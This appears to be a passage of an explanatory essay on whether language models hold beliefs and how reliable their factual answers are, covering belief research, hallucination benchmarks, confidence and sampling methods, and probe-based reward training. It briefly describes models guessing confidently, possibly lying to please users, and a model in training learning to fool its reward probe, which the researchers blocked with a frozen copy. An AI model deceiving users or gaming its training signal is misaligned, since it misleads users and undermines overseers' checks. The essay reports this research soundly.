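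Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation, for instance from a few worked examples in the prompt. Helton's argument might then show only that the information stored in the weights isn't belief, while the activations that arise as a model answers could still be beliefs. This meets the objection, but unless the system saves a correction made during a conversation, the next conversation starts with the old answer.

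### Do language models have beliefs?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have inner states that represent the world, according to every leading naturalistic theory of representation they survey. They leave open whether any of these states are beliefs, because beliefs also have to combine with goals to produce stable behaviour, and a small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. They suggest two possible answers to this worry. One is that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain answers that seem inconsistent, in which case some of the inconsistency would be lying.

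Coding agents have strengthened the case that language models have beliefs. They make plans, edit many files, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails, and it is natural to explain this behavior by their beliefs about the code. Goldstein and Levinstein still hesitate to attribute beliefs to them, partly because a user sets the goal and partly because agents often start each session with no memory of the last.

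Researchers who want to measure a model's beliefs also need a way to measure their strength. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model whether p is the case and comparing the probabilities of agreement and disagreement:

credence in p = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree)).

If a model gives a 60% probability to words of agreement, 20% to words of disagreement and 20% to evasive replies, we can leave out the evasive replies and estimate its credence as 0.6/0.8, or 75%. This method doesn't work for a model that can lie. According to Millière and Buckner, Keeling and Street object more generally that no method reliably converts the probability of some words into a degree of belief in the claim those words express.

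A study from September 2026 avoids relying on any single answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 questions to each of nine models about each of 500 cases in three settings. The models had to judge whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision, the assumption was

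log-odds of "yes" = α + β · (log-odds of z), with β above zero,

so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80–95% of the time. The predictions were much worse for weak models, which also tended to require more confidence when the researchers described a decision as a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the best models. For those models, one direct question about probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

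This is good evidence that it helps to describe the strongest models as having beliefs, at least about yes-or-no questions. It isn't evidence that truth guides them, because a consistently wrong model would be just as predictable. The beliefs may also be specific to one conversation. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, the reasoning text accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities they then gave.

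Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and argue that language models have beliefs and intentions in the full sense. Millière and Buckner summarize their argument as having three premises. We mean it literally when we say that models answer questions, we are reliable at identifying such acts in everyday life, and answering a question requires beliefs and intentions. A sceptic can object that people also say a recorded telephone menu answers their questions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the more modest view that models may have mental states that differ from ours, just as we credit animals with beliefs without assuming those beliefs are exactly like human ones.

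Sceptics think even this goes too far. Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together by probability without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan compared a model that only predicts text to Wikipedia, which contains the information that Burundi is south of Rwanda but doesn't literally know it. He argued that belief in the fullest sense requires the ability to distinguish truth from falsehood, and that nothing inside such a model could be sensitive to that difference. Truth probes are evidence against that last claim, because they find a difference between true and false statements even in base models.

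*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more cautious sceptical view. It responds to Jumbly Grindrod, who uses Ruth Millikan's theory of language to argue that models' sentences can be true or false because of how they map onto the world. The paper replies that this wouldn't show that the models mean anything by those sentences, and it finds no strong evidence of genuine intentionality.

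In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) suggests avoiding much of this dispute by looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that play roles like belief and desire but may lack some features of the human versions. Researchers could then ask whether a model has a state that represents Canberra as Australia's capital, and whether that state governs its answer, without first deciding whether the model has a mind.

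### Would people pass?

People often fail to meet these requirements too. Their answers depend on how someone words a question, they defer to those they want to please, and their degrees of belief don't obey the laws of probability. Most also know about Canberra only from what others have said or written. Someone who spent the week of the imagined move on an Antarctic expedition would keep saying "Canberra", as the model does.

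But the traveller would hear the news after coming home and would probably remember it. People also get constant correction that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, as when they walk into a closed door they thought was open. They meet the requirements better for everyday objects than for politics, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from a model. But a model's success on one subject is weak evidence of its success on another, and it may make mistakes in different places than a person would.

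None of the four requirements mentions consciousness, and a compass has no experiences. Some accounts of belief do include it. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing there is beer in the fridge depends partly on what you would do, such as going to the fridge when you want one, and partly on what you would feel, such as surprise at finding none. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) questions whether feelings belong in the definition, noting that Schwitzgebel gives no argument that including them explains more than leaving them out. On David Lewis's theory, a belief is whatever state fits our commonsense claims about beliefs and desires, and *AI Wellbeing* concludes that AI agents that store their plans and observations as sentences could well have such states. If Schwitzgebel is right, a model without feelings might meet all four requirements and still not fully believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia,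 but its answer would follow the facts just as closely.

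## How far can readers rely on what models say?

When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, fails to answer a factual question correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. It did this on 59% of the questions it failed, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

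The figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Models have to answer from memory, since Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the test as one without tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + unanswered questions).

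This formula leaves out right answers, so a model's hallucination rate can differ widely from the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, gets 60 wrong and declines the other 40. Its hallucination rate is 60%, but 60 of its 960 answers, about 6%, are wrong. Another model gets 300 right, gets 140 wrong and declines 560. Its hallucination rate is lower, at 20%, but about 32% of its answers are wrong.

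For some real models, the published scores are enough to work out both figures. The firm's net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, which gives approximately:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Share of full answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
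| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest hallucination rate in the table, but it also answers the most questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy, so it can't have been wrong on much more than a fifth of all the questions. A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, as LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, does with a rate of 8%.

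Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for other measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for the earlier GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's rate as 4.2% and then, within hours, as 2%. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) put it at 51%, evidently using a different measure.

### Knowing less or guessing more

Hallucination rates seem to vary between models partly because of how developers train them to behave when they lack an answer. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38 percentage points lower than for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Its accuracy was almost the same in Artificial Analysis' results, at 55% compared with 56%, so the newer model guessed much less without knowing more of the answers. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models also fell, from 92%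 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy.

Besides training, the length of a model's reasoning can affect how much it guesses. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at its medium effort setting and 11% at high effort. Developers also publish too little about their training to show which change reduced the guessing.

AA-Omniscience gives developers a reason to discourage guessing, which most tests reward. In Artificial Analysis' overall index, accuracy on the test counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. If Gemini 4 Argon guessed on every question it now leaves unanswered and got a tenth of them right, it would gain half a point on the index for accuracy and lose nearly five for hallucination. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero when the test launched in November 2025. The best score is now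 67, on a version without the questions that had become too easy.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Readers need some sign of whether a particular answer is wrong. The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is and ignore answers below some cutoff. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on PopQA, a set of questions, many about little-known subjects. With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of those answers were wrong.

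The model then stated its confidence in each answer. Selecting only the most confident 56% of answers removed 66% of the errors and kept 82% of the right answers, but 32% of the selected answers were still wrong.

Telling models to write "I don't know" when uncertain had less predictable effects. With this instruction, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions. Its error rate fell to 22%, but it also didn't answer more than half of the questions it would have got right. A small Llama model given the same instruction answered only 0.2% of the questions.

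Zong and colleagues' own method adds principles about honesty and a set of payoffs: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". With these payoffs, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 70%. GPT-5 mini again answered 56% of the questions, but only about 65% of its answers were right. A well-calibrated model that answered only when the payoffs favored it would have been right on more than 70% of the questions it answered. Across the three models, the method distinguished errors from right answers better on average than a simple confidence cutoff did, though not for GPT-5 mini.

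### Asking more than once

A reader can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy turns this into a number. Someone samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ p(g) · log₂ p(g),

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. Grouping by meaning matters because "Paris" and "It was in Paris" are different strings but the same answer. If ten answers about an author's birthplace all name one city, H is 0. If they name five cities twice each, H is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, which suggests that the model is making the answer up.

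Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version of the same idea, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ.

Agreement between answers doesn't help when a model keeps making the same mistake. Mistral-7B answered "Caerleon" 29 out of 30 times to the question about the Welsh World Heritage Site, so its answers had a semantic entropy of only about 0.2 bits, compared with 4.9 bits if all 30 had been different. The method can also give false alarms, since ten answers to "Name a river in France" might name ten different rivers and all be correct.

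### The mistake that every signal misses

In the Caerleon case, a probe on the model's activations gave the right answer a higher score, so probes can catch some errors that repeated sampling misses. But users of commercial products can't run probes, because they don't have access to the activations. Probes are also much weaker at detecting errors that come from a strong association with a familiar subject, and they may detect something other than truth.

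All three methods can fail together. A model trained on hundreds of web pages that repeat one mistake may state high confidence in the mistake and repeat it in every sample. A probe may also classify the mistake as true, as happened when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents that gave the wrong temperature for baking cakes. Because all three signals depend on what the model learned, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses.

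### Using probes to reduce hallucination

Developers can also use probes during training. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, did this with Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, started with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the individual claims in Gemma's answers and used web search to label each as supported or hallucinated. The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict these labels, then used them as follows:

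1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer as Gemma writes it.
2. A second estimates the probability that each claim is a hallucination.
3. If that probability is high, Gemma gets a separate prompt where it must keep the claim, retract it or correct it.
4. Two further probes score the result, one for retractions and the other for corrections. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

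A model trained against a probe might learn to change its activations so that the probe gives wrong readings. The researchers therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training could raise its reward only through the text it wrote. After training, the probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's.

With the whole apparatus running, including the choice of the best of 32 attempts at each correction, the model hallucinated 58% less than the original. The researchers divide this into three parts:

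- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting the corrections and retractions into the answer while the model was still writing it. The model was then less likely to build on an early mistake, and perhaps more careful in general.
- 13 points came from repairing individual claims.

When no corrections were inserted during writing, the reduction was 31%. This is more than the 23 points left after subtracting the 35, presumably because more false claims then remained to be repaired. Without corrections, the trained model made as many claims as the original (about 63 per answer), so it had not simply become vaguer. With corrections, it made about 7% fewer.

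Someone who uses the trained model without the probes gets only the 10-point part of the reduction. Much of the rest didn't require the new training. The original Gemma achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% with the same probes and with its corrections inserted as it wrote. It could already improve its answers when the probes identified which claim to reconsider.

This supports the idea that models have internal information they don't use. So does another comparison, in which the researchers chose the best of 256 attempted corrections. Choosing with the probes had a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than choosing by Gemma's written grades. However, the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma had only an instruction, so some of the gap may come from that training.

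Most of the unused information also seems to be doubt about a claim, which is enough to retract it, rather than the knowledge needed to correct it. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model replaced 22% with a correct claim, properly retracted 36%, and mishandled the other 42%, so it corrected only about 12% of all its hallucinations.

*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, suggests three reasons why Gemma might not use this information unprompted. A prompt may not make clear whether the user wants accurate recall or fiction. Gemma's earlier post-training may have rewarded confident invention. The part of the network that checks facts may be poorly connected to the part that generates them. The experiment doesn't test these explanations against one another.

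Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final answers. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of false claim, the probes will learn to accept it too, and Gemini will mark those claims correct when it grades the answers. The researchers checked samples by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The study also covers only one fairly small model. A much stronger test would use other models and have human fact-checkers grade the answers.

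### Checks outside the model

Checking a model's claim against something outside the model can catch a falsehood even when the model states it confidently and consistently. If a model looks up Australia's capital on a government website, its answer can track the facts even if nothing in its weights tracks them.

A model that searches for sources may find unreliable pages, misread a page, or cite one that doesn't support its claim. Readers can't assume that anyone has checked for these errors. In AA-Briefcase, another of Artificial Analysis' tests, an AI grader can't open the sources that a model cites and is told to judge citations on "whether they are present, specific, and well-formed in the submission". Other items in the grading can still catch wrong facts, but a well-formed citation doesn't show that the page supports the claim, so readers have to open the page to check.

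Readers can check a model's claims about code more directly by running the code. To test a claim that a program sorts lists correctly, they can run it on a thousand lists and compare the results with the correct answers. This checks only those lists, though, and the program might still fail on an empty one.

Proof checkers such as Lean go further because they can establish claims about infinitely many cases. To prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n). The checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of arithmetic and rejects any wrong step, however persuasive the explanation around it. It therefore doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or a guessing model wrote the proof.

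The reader still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the English one. Someone might state Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally limit it to numbers that are both above 2 and below 2. No such numbers exist, so the statement is trivially true, and the checker will accept a one-line proof of it even though that proof doesn't establish Goldbach's conjecture.

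Developers look for cheaper signals partly because outside checks can be expensive. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 steps of training, while the probes cost about $3,800.

### What a fluent answer is worth

Fluency is evidence that an answer is correct only if correct answers are more likely to be fluent than wrong ones. Current models write their wrong answers about as well as their correct ones, so fluency hardly changes the odds. A reader should start from how often the model is correct on similar questions. An outside check can change the odds much more than fluency does.

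Readers can be most confident in a model's answer when someone has checked it. Suppose 80% of a model's programs work, so the odds that any one of them works are 4 to 1. If every working program passes a set of tests and only 10% of faulty ones do, passing raises the odds to 40 to 1, or about 98%. If half the faulty programs pass, passing raises the odds only to 8 to 1, or about 89%. Without a test, the probability stays at 80%, however clearly the model explains the code.

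A strong model is usually right about well-documented facts, such as Australia's capital, and a reader can reasonably rely on its answer when little is at stake. The main exceptions are popular misconceptions and facts that may have changed since training. But a fact isn't well documented just because its subject is famous. Models are trained on a great deal of text about Barack Obama or Andrej Karpathy, and this familiarity can produce a confident wrong answer about a birthplace or a research paper. Asking without suggesting an answer also helps, since a model may agree with a guess only because the user offered it.

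A fluent answer about an obscure fact may be as likely to be wrong as right. GPT-5 mini's unfiltered answers on PopQA were right 47% of the time. Exact dates, page numbers and quotations shouldn't raise a reader's confidence, because a model can easily invent those too. An answer is more likely to be right if it comes from a model that often declines to answer, as the low error rate of Gemini 4 Argon's answers suggests. Even then, it is still best to check the answer. A reader who gets "Caerleon" in answer to the question about Wales can check the official list of World Heritage Sites, where the entry for 2000 is Blaenavon.
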